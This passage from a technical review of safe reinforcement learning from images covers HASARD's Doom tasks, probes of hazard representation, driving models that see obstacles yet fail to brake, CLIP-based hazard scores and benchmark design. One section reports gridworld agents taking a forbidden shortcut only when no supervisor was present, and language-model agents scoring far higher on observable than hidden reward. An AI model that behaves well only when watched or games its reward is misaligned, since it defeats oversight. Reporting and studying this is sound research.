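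In Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, players can push a barrel away from creatures before blowing it up, but the algorithms never learned to do this. Pushing earns no immediate reward, and going near a barrel is risky because an explosion at close range injures the agent and incurs cost. Agents therefore tended to avoid barrels and had little chance to learn that pushing them is useful.

But this missed opportunity can't explain most of the gap, because PPO-PID was already at 60 per cent of the human's reward at Level 2, where pushing isn't available, and fell only to 55 per cent at Level 3. The main cause may be the difficulty of judging how far a creature is from a barrel. The task depends heavily on that judgement, but the developers didn't include this task in their depth and segmentation tests.

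The comparison with a human has several other weaknesses. One person's habits can shift a score, and so can luck over ten episodes. The developers expect that a better player could score higher. The human could also use all of Doom's actions, while the agent had a simplified set. The simplified set probably made learning easier for the agent, because agents did much worse with the full set. The images were the same with both sets, so the drop is another sign that having to explore more actions adds a lot of difficulty.

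Levels are also hard to compare because several features change at once. An agent that scores lower at Level 3 may have met a new visual problem, a new strategic problem or a level with less reward to collect. Comparing its scores with the human's partly corrects for differences in available reward, but can't separate visual difficulty from strategic difficulty, because a person both sees better than the agent and understands what goggles are for.

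### How much to attribute to vision

The evidence for a visual explanation is strongest in Precipice Plunge. If PPO-PID gained as much from a depth map at Level 2 as PPO did, its reward would rise from 162 to about 217, close to the human's 226. This may be an overestimate, because PPO could use depth to find bigger drops as well as safer ones, while PPO-PID's safety constraint would keep it from taking the bigger ones. But even half that gain would close a substantial part of the gap. In Armament Burden, labelling every object would close only about a tenth of the gap, and the human's advantage seems to come mainly from strategy.

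Nothing comparable is available for the other four tasks, Volcanic Venture, Remedy Rush, Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma. They may all contain large visual difficulties, but their scores alone aren't enough to tell. CRAX's results make it likely that learning from images lowers reward and makes it harder to stay within a budget, even in simple navigation. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from interpreting the images and how much from missing information about the agent's speed and surroundings.

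Vision is therefore only part of what makes these tasks hard, though in some tasks it may be the largest part. Agents with good sensor readings also fail to explore, to connect an action with a distant reward or to earn much within a budget. The evidence is thinnest on the most important safety question, which is how many injuries an agent would avoid if it could see every ledge, barrel and bystander correctly. HASARD's depth and segmentation tests did not measure this. The depth test used an agent that ignored harm, and the segmentation test used a task in which harm meant carrying too much weight.

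## Telling a failure to see a hazard from a failure to act on it

When an agent in Collateral Damage kills a bystander, the simulator adds the same cost whatever the cause. The agent's network may have held no information about the bystander. It may have encoded the bystander's position, but that information had too little effect on the choice of action. Or the bystander may have walked into the rocket's path after launch, when the agent could no longer prevent the death.

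*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes in driving models by testing whether the network's representation (the numbers it computes from the image) contains the hazard, whether changing the hazard changes the action, and whether a safe action is possible. A better encoder helps an agent that doesn't represent the hazard, but not one that represents it and drives on. Neither a better encoder nor a stronger response helps when no safe action is left.

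### A test for each cause

A linear probe tests whether a network represents the hazard. Wijmans and colleagues used one to detect collisions from their blind agents' memory. Here it predicts from the trained network's internal values h whether a scene contains a hazard:

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are the probe's own weights and σ turns the sum into a probability. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. In HASARD, h could be the 512 values of the GRU, and the simulator could supply the labels, such as whether a barrel's blast would reach a creature.

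Researchers often report a probe's success as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with a hazard than to a randomly chosen scene without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Researchers can test whether a hazard influences the agent's action by rendering the same moment with and without the hazard and keeping everything else the same, including the agent's own speed. Suppose an agent fires with probability 0.60 when no bystander is near the target and 0.58 when one is. The bystander has almost no influence on the decision, whether or not the network represents the bystander. If the agent has recurrent memory, the researcher must also remove the bystander from earlier frames, because the memory may still hold information about it.

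Giving the agent the hazard's position tests whether an adequate response exists. Adding it as another input, as HASARD did with depth, is a weak version of this test, because the network can fail to use the new input just as it failed to use the image. A stronger version uses the position to restrict the agent's actions, for example by blocking any shot that the simulator predicts will kill someone.

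| Cause of the collision | Probe | Removing the hazard | Constraining the action with the true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard not represented | Fails | Action hardly changes | Prevents the collision |
| Represented, but with too little influence | Succeeds | Action changes too little | Prevents the collision |
| No adequate response available | May succeed or fail | Action may change a lot | Collision still happens |

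Constraining the agent's action prevents a collision whether the agent failed to represent the hazard or represented it but didn't respond. Only the probe distinguishes these two cases, so weaknesses in the probe make the diagnosis less reliable.

### What a probe cannot show

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train a probe separately from the network it examines, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. An untrained HASARD encoder still passes on much of the image, so a probe might find a large creature in its output before the agent has learned anything. Belinkov describes two useful checks: running the same probe on an untrained network and testing how well the probe can learn randomly assigned labels.

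Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to what information a network uses. They trained an image network to count shapes, then copied internal values from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the parts of the network that represented individual shapes, but replacing those values didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same parts, yet replacing their values could change the answer from one to two. The experiment covered only a single small network.

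A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a network may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. For example, a network that stores the positions of a barrel and a creature has enough information to calculate the distance between them, but no weighted sum of the coordinates equals that distance.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applied probes to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents saw symbols instead of images and had to track a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s so far was even. On a task based on barcode checksums, the agent fell 82 per cent short of the best achievable reward, and the probe did barely better than always guessing the most common state. The same kind of network could learn the state perfectly when given labels, but the agent had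 not learned it from reward. On another task the agent fell 59 per cent short, but the probe beat the same guess by 62 percentage points. Reward alone would not have distinguished this failure to use the state from the earlier failure to learn it.

Allchin also tested agents on 153 randomly generated tasks. In 106, the agents didn't learn the state adequately, in 21 they learned it but still earned too little reward, and in 26 they succeeded. These proportions depend on the mix of tasks, and Allchin chose to include many that were likely to be hard. Still, both failures do occur in agents that learn from reward.

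Allchin tested whether agents use the state they represent by editing the internal values that encoded it. Across five agents trained on one task, the edit changed the action as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, while a random edit of the same size did so in 4 to 7 per cent. Some of these agents evidently used the state, while others showed no sign of doing so. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly edited an agent's memory, then decoded its plan again to see how the plan had changed.

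### A driving model that represents the obstacle and hits it

Cercola and colleagues applied all three tests to Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. It takes images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what to do, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers did not train the model further.

One study tested a driving model in the CARLA simulator by placing stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane and rendering matching scenes without them. A linear probe on the model's visual representation separated occupied from empty lanes with an AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths entered the obstacle's footprint, as did 65.0 per cent at a second set of sites. Every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 metres produced such paths. The model did respond to the obstacles, and most of its plans at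 8 metres slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

The AUC is limited evidence that the model recognizes hazards, because the probe only had to tell an occupied lane from an empty one. The probe stopped working when Cercola and colleagues applied it to images from another simulator. After they retrained it on those images, it distinguished cars from empty road more easily than stopped cars from cars driving ahead. The model clearly represents that something is in the lane, but it is less clear that it represents the thing as a hazard.

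The researchers measured each input's influence on the plan by removing one input at a time in 120 recorded driving clips. Removing the speed history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips, chosen for unusual events such as roadworks, it shifted the plan about twelve times as far. Vision had relatively more influence on steering. Replacing the model's written explanation had the smallest effect on the planned distance.

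A ratio of twelve to one isn't a fault in itself, because where a car will be in six seconds depends heavily on its present speed. A good driver's plan on a clear road would show the same pattern. The obstacle scenes are better evidence of a fault, because the plan should have changed more there than it did. In one of these tests, the researchers turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

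The researchers then supplied the obstacle's exact position and length. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by starting from random values and refining them in small steps. At each step, the researchers added a correction:

x_next = x + Δt·v(x) − η∇E(x),

where x is the partly formed path, v(x) the model's own refinement, and E a penalty that grows as the path runs past a safe stopping point. The last term pushes the path back towards that point, with a strength set by η.

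This cut the share of intruding paths from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent at the first set of sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 per cent at the second. All the remaining intrusions at the first set involved obstacles 8 metres away, which was too close for the car to stop. About three quarters of the intrusions there were therefore avoidable. That proportion depends on how far away the researchers placed the obstacles, so it can't be applied to accidents in general.

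The result shows that a safe plan existed. It doesn't prove that the model could have braked properly by itself, because a strong enough correction would shorten almost any path. Tests in which the model could keep replanning as it drove also support the existence of a safe plan. In 24 simulated scenes, a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake. The model slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them. With the correction and the exact position, it never hit the car.

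The model's own representation also contained much of the necessary position information. When the researchers estimated the obstacle's distance from that representation instead of supplying it, intrusions at the second set of sites fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. Together with the probe, this is strong evidence that the model failed in these scenes mainly because the position information had too little influence on its plan.

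It is less clear what this implies for agents like those in HASARD, because Alpamayo-1.5 is a pretrained driving model and nearly all the obstacles were stationary. Cercola and colleagues also note that driving records rarely show a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, because human drivers avoid that situation. An agent trained by trial and error has many such encounters early on and is penalized for each collision, so its actions may come to depend more on the hazards it represents. HASARD's experiments did not test this.

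### Avoiding a hazard without seeing it

A policy can also avoid a hazard that has no influence on its actions. Cercola and colleagues gave another driving model, VaVAM, the same frame repeatedly instead of video. Its paths stopped entering the obstacle's footprint, but only because they had become too short to reach it.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real camera images. They took frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, digitally removed the pedestrian, and compared the plans that six driving policies made from the two versions. The table shows how far each policy planned to drive and how often its plan, at 8 metres per second, collided with the pedestrian's recorded path.

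| Policy | Planned distance relative to a human driver | Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions, pedestrian removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5 | 36.6 |

DiffusionDrive had few collisions, but it had nearly as few when it was shown no pedestrian. It was safe mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as a human would. A benchmark that counted collisions would rank it well above AutoVLA, although seeing the pedestrian made little difference to either model.

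In a second set of 246 scenes, Yang and colleagues found 787 cases where the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of them (1.9 per cent). Darkening the image to resemble night moved every policy's plan further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

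The policies made each plan from recorded data, without driving on and receiving new observations, so some might have reacted later. In many cases the researchers also gave the policy a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second when the car had been stationary, which could confuse a policy that takes several frames as input. These weaknesses make 1.9 per cent a poor estimate of how often such cars would yield on the road, but a low collision rate can still come from driving a short distance.

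### A vision-language model as hazard scorer

A safety method can also appear to work for a reason its designers did not intend. The CLIP warnings described in the previous section come from a method that *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) proposed for agents that act on numerical readings. CLIP compared each rendered image with four captions describing safe driving and four describing danger.

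These comparisons affected training in two ways. The agent received a small reward bonus when the image resembled the safe captions:

bonus = 0.1 × κ × (similarity to the safe captions),

where κ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when one group of captions fits the image clearly better than the other. The average similarity to the danger captions also fed into the multiplier λ, so that the price on harm could rise before collisions accumulated.

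At the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne*, the full method had an average cost of 22.5, within the budget of 25, and a return of 31.8. PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP had a cost of 55.8 and a return of 0.7. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, with medium traffic, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Tetteh and Fleming called these episodes catastrophes and took the results as evidence that CLIP could detect danger in advance.

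Tetteh and Fleming revised this account in September, in the paper that found no rise in CLIP's scores before collisions. They also found that the term added to the multiplier had almost no effect, tightening the budget of 25 by only about 0.001. The method averaged the scores over a whole round of training before using them, so even a perfect detector's information about when hazards occurred would have been lost.

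The high returns on FormulaOne came mostly from the bonus. CLIP's similarity scores, rescaled to 0–1, averaged a little over 0.6. Ignoring the confidence weight, a bonus of 0.1 × 0.64 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 64, which is about the return of the versions without that weight. When Tetteh and Fleming left out the bonus, the full method's return in evaluation was 0.06.

The MetaDrive results changed too. The table gives the percentage of catastrophes without and with the CLIP signals.

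| Traffic and map | June, without | June, with | September, without | September, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |

The improvement at the medium setting disappeared, and a new one appeared at the hard setting. The June evaluation was meant to use unfamiliar scenarios, but a numbering error caused it to reuse training scenarios, as did the September evaluation. Some of the improvement at the hard setting may come from driving less. At that setting, 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

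### What the score measured

In October, Tetteh and Fleming tested the score on FormulaOne agents that had never received it in training (*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, 2026). The confidence weight fell for about 20 steps before contact. But it fell more when the nearest hazard was far away than when it was close, the opposite of what one would expect from a hazard detector. They didn't test this difference formally.

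The image's similarity to the safe captions fell before contact, and it fell almost as much when the researchers rewrote those captions to say that the car was not driving safely. With captions about unrelated subjects, such as a bowl of fruit, similarity rose. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that CLIP was mainly measuring how much the image looked like a racing car on a track. A car veering off course stops matching that description, often before it hits anything. A larger version of CLIP did score the image as more similar to the danger captions before contact, but the researchers didn't test whether it was responding to the hazard.

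They then trained new agents at MetaDrive's hard setting and changed only the confidence weight in the reward bonus.

| Confidence weight during training | Episodes ending in catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|
| No CLIP signals | 28.1 |
| Calculated from the current image | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 17.6 |
| Copied from a different episode | 21.0 |

Agents with a fixed weight had significantly fewer catastrophes than agents without CLIP. They differed by only 1.6 points from agents whose weight depended on the image, but Tetteh and Fleming caution that the experiment was too small to show that these two groups were equivalent.

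This experiment tests only part of the June method. It uses the same kind of confidence weight and reward bonus but leaves out the multiplier term that was supposed to provide the early warning. The omission matters less than it otherwise would because that term was negligible in the earlier September analysis.

In the earlier papers' formula, the confidence weight multiplies the similarity to the safe captions, which also comes from the current image. If the October agents kept that formula, those with a fixed weight still received some visual information through their reward. The result therefore shows that the confidence weight didn't need to depend on the image, but not that the whole bonus could be independent of it. Replacing the entire bonus with a constant would show whether it could.

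A nearly constant bonus could reduce catastrophes without any hazard detection. If crashing or leaving the road ends an episode early, a bonus at every step gives the agent a reason to keep the episode going, perhaps by driving less. Tetteh and Fleming don't establish the cause, but early warning is unlikely because they found no change in the confidence weight before contact across 416 collisions in MetaDrive's standard view.

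### What a collision or a clean record proves

A collision doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to harm. An agent that can't distinguish a bystander from the wall behind them can't choose the safe shots, so it will kill bystanders if it keeps shooting, however large the penalty for their deaths. A large enough penalty may make it stop shooting altogether.

A death does not necessarily mean that the agent failed to see a hazard or to act on it. HASARD's budget in Collateral Damage allows an average of five dead bystanders per episode. An agent could see every bystander, predict their movements correctly and still kill five, because training gives it no reason to kill fewer. Lowering the budget and observing which shots the agent gives up would help to show whether poor perception caused the deaths. An agent that recognises the danger should mostly give up shots near bystanders, while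 one that doesn't will give up safe and dangerous shots alike.

A clean record doesn't prove the agent perceived the hazard, either. To claim that it did, researchers need to show that its behaviour changes in the right direction when the hazard is present and that it still makes progress on its task. The distinction matters most when an agent changes after testing. Yang and colleagues warn that DiffusionDrive is safe only while its plans stay short, so if further training made it drive farther, the collisions could return even if its vision got no worse.

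## Designing environments in which a safety score can be interpreted

Diagnosing collisions with probes and matched scenes takes a lot of work. A designer can avoid some of this work by building an environment in which a bad score has few possible explanations. The simplest way is to remove perception from the task, but HASARD does the opposite and includes vision in what it measures. There are good arguments for both choices, and one environment can serve both purposes.

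### The case for removing perception

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent receives the grid as a table of numbers, one for each cell. In nearly all of the worlds this table contains the whole state, so the agent can't overlook a hazard or misjudge its distance.

Each world has two scores. The agent learns from the reward, while a performance function that it never receives measures what the designers want. In one world, the agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a forbidden tile. The reward deducts 30 points for crossing the tile only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 points either way. Agents trained with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was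 away. The tile and the supervisor were both in the agents' observations, so they misbehaved because the reward didn't penalize it, not because of poor perception.

Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem. In a robustness problem, the reward already measures what the designers want, but the agent has trouble earning it. Training pushes the agent to become more robust because that earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. Failing to see a hazard that carries a penalty is a robustness problem, so researchers who worry mainly about much more capable agents could expect vision to improve anyway and leave it out of their environments.

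Gridworlds are also easy to run and serve as a minimum test, because an algorithm that is unsafe in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Researchers now test language models in them too. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives agents the layout, coordinates and rules of five of these worlds but does not mention safety to them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents in the supervisor world averaged 25.8 on the reward they could observe and 12.3 on the hidden one.

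Even without a camera, agents can fail for reasons unrelated to their objectives. In another of the 2017 worlds, agents trained with two algorithms learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge and were then tested with the bridge moved by one cell. Reaching the goal is worth 50, but their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, although their observations included the new layout. In an island world, the agent also received its distance from the water, but both algorithms stepped into the water more than 100 times during training because neither had a way to use a safety constraint.

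### The case for keeping the camera

Cars, drones and assistive robots act on images, so HASARD argues that safety research has to include vision if its results are to apply to them. An agent that is safe when given exact coordinates may be dangerous when it has to estimate them from images.

Some safe behaviour is also needed only because perception is limited. A driver slows down before a blind corner, and a careful shooter looks behind a pillar before firing at the barrel next to it. An agent that knows the complete state never needs to do either, so a test with complete information can't show whether it would take these precautions when its view was limited. Leike and colleagues propose three-dimensional worlds with physics as a next step, and point out that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

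HASARD's developers acknowledge that an agent that excels in Doom would be nowhere near able to drive a car. The graphics are coarse, the physics is simple and most actions are either on or off. They argue that the game is still useful for studying depth perception, short-term prediction and memory because it takes little compute to run. A HASARD score is therefore better evidence about a learning method than about any particular vision system. Researchers could check how much their conclusions depend on Doom's appearance by changing the textures and seeing whether the same methods still perform best.

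### One task, several kinds of observation

An environment can serve both purposes if it offers the same task with different observations. The map, hazards, rewards, costs, actions and length of training stay the same, and every agent has a memory and observes its own speed. The table shows four versions and what we can learn from each comparison.

| The agent receives | Compare it with | The difference reflects |
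|---|---|---|
| The full state | A scripted safe policy | Learning, exploration and objectives |
| The state of visible objects only | The full state | What the camera can't show |
| The camera image | The state of visible objects | Interpreting the image |
| No image | The camera image | Whether the agent uses its camera |

The version without an image matters because an agent may not need to see, as the blind PointGoal agents showed. If a blind agent does as well as one with a camera, the task doesn't measure vision. In HASARD, however, blanking the whole screen would remove too much, because the lower part of the image displays the player's health, weapons and ammunition. In Volcanic Venture, the agent can tell from its falling health that it is standing on lava. A fair test would black out the scene but keep this display, and an agent might then learn to find the edge of the lava by stepping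 on it and seeing its health fall.

A passive policy, which never acts, is another useful control. Its cost measures how much harm happens without the agent's involvement, and its reward measures how much an agent can get by doing nothing. Its overall score depends on how the designer combines the two. In most of the 2017 gridworlds, which deduct a point per step for up to 100 steps, an agent that stands still scores −100. In the world with a pushable box, an agent that pushes the box irretrievably into a corner and reaches the goal in ten steps scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. Leike and colleagues accept that a harmless agent can score lower than a harmful one, because they want the performance function to represent everything the designer cares about. HASARD reports reward and cost separately, which makes passivity easier to spot. With a cost budget of zero, its constrained agents mostly ended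 up doing nothing.

A human player can show whether the image contains enough information, provided the person sees the same 128 by 72 pixels as the network and has the same actions. If the person earns a good reward at low cost, the image contains enough information. If the person fails, the information may be missing, or the person may need more practice.

### Splitting a cost into parts

In an invented example, an agent with a camera has an average cost of 30 per episode, an agent with the full state has 12, and a scripted safe policy has 2. All three earn about the same reward. The camera agent's cost is 28 units above the scripted policy's. Changing the observation from pixels to state removes 18 of those units (64 per cent) and leaves 10.

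If an agent given the state of only the visible objects incurs a cost of 16, then 14 of the 18 units come from interpreting the image and 4 come from hazards that are hidden or out of view. Better vision could remove the 14, but removing the 4 would require a wider view, a better memory or more caution.

This split is approximate. A list of positions is easier to learn from than an image, so some of the 14 units might disappear with longer training or a pretrained encoder. The benefit of better vision also depends on how well the agent responds to what it sees, so a different learning algorithm could produce a different split. Poor exploration or clumsy control could also cause some of the 10 units that remain with full state, so they can't all be attributed to bad objectives.

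Constrained algorithms complicate the comparison between agents trained from pixels and from state. With a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian would push the cost of both agents towards 25, and most of the difference between them would show up in the reward. Researchers can instead train each agent at several budgets, plot reward against cost, and compare costs at the same reward. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a difference in reward can't be converted into a difference in cost at a fixed rate.

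### Visual load and safety conflict

Visual load is how hard it is to make out the hazards. Safety conflict is how much reward an agent has to give up to stay safe. HASARD's levels often raise both together, so a drop in score could come from either change. In Remedy Rush, for example, the environment gets darker and healing items get scarcer.

A better design varies the visual load and the conflict between reward and safety separately. In Volcanic Venture, a designer could raise the visual load by giving the lava a texture more like rock. Items can lie on lava as well as on platforms, so the designer could raise the conflict by making the items on lava more valuable, without changing the picture. Applying neither change, either one, or both gives four versions of the task.

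If the cost rises with the new texture only when the items on lava are valuable, poor vision does harm mainly when the agent has a reason to go near the hazard. If the cost rises by the same amount whether or not the items are valuable, the agent is probably stepping on lava by mistake while doing something else. An agent with access to the full state provides a check, because its results shouldn't change with the texture. If they do, the designer has changed more than the task's appearance.

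A task also needs enough conflict between reward and safety to test safety. At Level 1 of CRAX's Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even plain PPO finished within the cost budget, though it ignores cost, so any algorithm can look safe on these tasks. Point Goal is more informative, because PPO's cost there is about four times the budget, but the conflict may still be mild. In one illustrated episode, PPO reached 33 goals by going straight through hazards. CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, reached 31 while going around most of them.

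### Whether the agent could have avoided the harm

According to HASARD, its tasks are designed so that an agent can always avoid costs. An agent could often do this by standing still, so the claim is interesting only for agents that also earn reward. Whether an agent can always avoid costs while earning reward depends on what it knows.

Let C_state(r) be the lowest expected cost for a policy that knows the full state and earns a reward of at least r, and let C_image(r) be the lowest for a policy that has only the images so far. C_image(r) can't be smaller, because a policy with full knowledge could always ignore the extra information. If C_image(r) is larger, the difference is expected cost that even perfect interpretation of the images can't prevent at that level of reward.

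A blind corner shows how such a gap arises. A robot travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs a distance of

vt + v² / 2a

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres. If a person steps out from behind the corner 1.2 metres ahead and the robot can only brake, it will hit them at about 1.1 metres per second, however good its vision is. At 1.7 metres per second it would have stopped after 1.15 metres, just in time.

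The robot could therefore have avoided this collision only by recognising that someone might be behind the corner and slowing down before the person was visible. A test that uses the simulator's full state, including the person's position, would classify the collision as easily avoidable and miss the need for this caution.

Moving more slowly over the last 5 metres before the corner also adds 0.44 seconds. If each second is worth 1 unit of reward and a collision has a cost of 1 with a multiplier λ of 2, slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance of someone stepping out is above 22 per cent. Below that, even a robot that sees and reasons perfectly will keep its speed and occasionally hit someone, because its designers set the collision penalty too low to prevent this.

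To separate these cases, the simulator can record the agent's speed and its distance from the hazard when the hazard first came into view. If that distance was longer than the stopping distance, the agent reacted too late or not at all. If it was shorter, the designer can calculate whether a reasonable approach speed would have prevented the collision. The stopping distance should account for reaction time, including the wait for the next decision. At HASARD's rate of one decision every 0.11 seconds, this wait adds at most 0.23 metres for a robot moving at 2 metres per second.

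In Remedy Rush, the periodic darkness creates a similar gap. The agent can stand still, walk from memory or look for the night-vision goggles, which remain visible in the dark. Memory helps only with items that were there before the lights went out. The game adds four harmful items at random places every 120 ticks (3.4 seconds), so an agent without goggles can walk into an item it never had a chance to see, even if it remembers the room perfectly.

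To judge whether an agent could have avoided a harmful item in the dark, a designer would need to know whether the item was ever visible and whether the agent had time to fetch the goggles. Even with the goggles, the agent has to learn to recognise the items again, because the whole scene turns green.

Volcanic Venture has a safeguard against unavoidable harm. At the higher levels, the platforms move at intervals and may leave the agent standing on lava, so the game makes the agent briefly invulnerable after each change. The safeguard works only if this period is long enough for the agent to see the new layout, turn and reach a platform.

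In Precipice Plunge, the agent may not be able to descend without harm. The text of the HASARD paper places each row of pillars 192 units below the last at Levels 2 and 3 and varies the height of each pillar by up to 50 units. If the heights are random and independent, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of pillars in neighbouring rows would be within the safe drop of 96 units. The paper also gives a formula that would vary the heights by up to 96 units, which would make one pair in eight safe. With a variation of only 50 units, an agent could hardly descend without damage unless the pillars' movement at Level 3 brought them closer together. Running a scripted policy with full state would show whether a harmless descent is possible before any damage is attributed to poor depth perception.

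### How many runs are enough

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different costs because they start from different random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of CRAX's Level 1 tasks. For final reward and cost, half the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval averaged about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five.

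In the invented example, the costs of 30 and 12 differed by 18. If both costs had these typical margins and their errors were independent, the difference would be 18 ± 29 with two seeds, which is compatible with vision having no effect. It would be 18 ± 13 with three seeds and 18 ± 7 with five. Even with five seeds, the share of the excess cost associated with the change of observation could range from about 50 to 75 per cent.

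These margins are averages, and some tasks need more runs. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5 per cent in Point Goal and Point Circle but stayed around 30 per cent in Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be due to chance. In Point Push and Reacher Reach, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The main seed study used numerical observations, and the intervals were wider in the separate comparison with images.

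Simulation speed limits how many of these runs a research group can complete. HASARD reports 53,985 frames per second for its own environments and 180 for Safety-Gymnasium in a two-hour test on identical hardware. At those rates, 500 million steps take about two and a half hours in HASARD and 32 days in Safety-Gymnasium. A study with four kinds of observation, four combinations of visual load and conflict, and ten seeds for each would need 160 runs of that length. On one machine, they would take 17 days in HASARD and 14 years in Safety-Gymnasium.

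The comparison measured whole training systems, so it exaggerates the difference between the simulators. HASARD ran with Sample-Factory, a library built for fast parallel training, while Safety-Gymnasium ran with the default settings of a different library. When Tomilin and colleagues simulated many copies of Safety-Gymnasium at once, without training an agent, it reached 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. CRAX reached about a million steps per second on two of the three tasks they compared, again with numerical observations. Speed is a good reason to accept simple graphics, but a researcher should measure it with the observations and training method the study will use.

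### Safe and unsafe versions of the same movement

A robot that fails to do something dangerous may have recognised the danger, or it may have lacked the skill to do it. The benchmark *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tries to distinguish these cases with pairs of scenes that require the same movement. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. The robot should complete the safe task and refuse the unsafe one.

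The benchmark contains 40 tasks, and the experiments used six. The researchers used 600 demonstrations of safe tasks to train four vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements. They then tested the models on both versions. Besides success, they recorded whether the robot reached a "commit" point, after which the outcome was imminent. This measure includes attempts in which the robot does nearly everything necessary to cause harm and then drops the object. The table gives averages over the six tasks, in per cent of attempts.

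| Model | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Commit point reached, unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| VLA-Adapter | 23 | 19 | 38 |
| NORA | 25 | 19 | 42 |
| π0 | 31 | 26 | 52 |

OpenVLA-OFT could hardly complete even the safe tasks, so results from the unsafe tasks alone would make it seem by far the safest model. All four models completed the unsafe tasks roughly three quarters to five sixths as often as the safe ones, so differences in skill explain most of the differences in harm. The models also completed more of the unsafe tasks as training on safe demonstrations made them more skilful.

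In a task with an egg and a microwave, the models may sometimes have responded to the danger. π0 reached the commit point in 11 per cent of attempts at the unsafe version, compared with 35 per cent at the safe version, and NORA in 8 per cent compared with 48. But VLA-Adapter showed no such drop, and the drop in the other two could also have been because the object in the unsafe version was harder to handle.

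The models had never seen an example of refusal, so it isn't surprising that they carried on. The results show that learning to perform safe tasks doesn't teach a model to refuse unsafe ones, but they leave open whether such models could learn to refuse. The test also doesn't isolate vision, because the twins usually differ in their written instructions as well as in what the camera sees, and a model could recognise the danger from the words alone.

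Chen and colleagues also placed a separate vision-language model between the robot model and its actions, to block any it classified as dangerous. It was good at detecting electrical hazards but never blocked the robot from throwing valuables, such as a gold ring, into the bin. It also blocked some safe tasks because flames were visible. The robot's failures therefore can't all have the same remedy, since the second model could recognise some hazards but not others.

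A first-person environment could use the same idea with a purely visual difference. In Remedy Rush, a designer could place either a healing item or a harmful one at the end of the same path, keeping everything else the same. An agent that collects the healing item and leaves the harmful one can evidently tell them apart and act on the difference. If the agent reaches neither item, it may have avoided the harmful one only because it moves poorly.

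### When a safety score mostly measures general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. For language models, they combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score across models. About half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Developers could therefore improve these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

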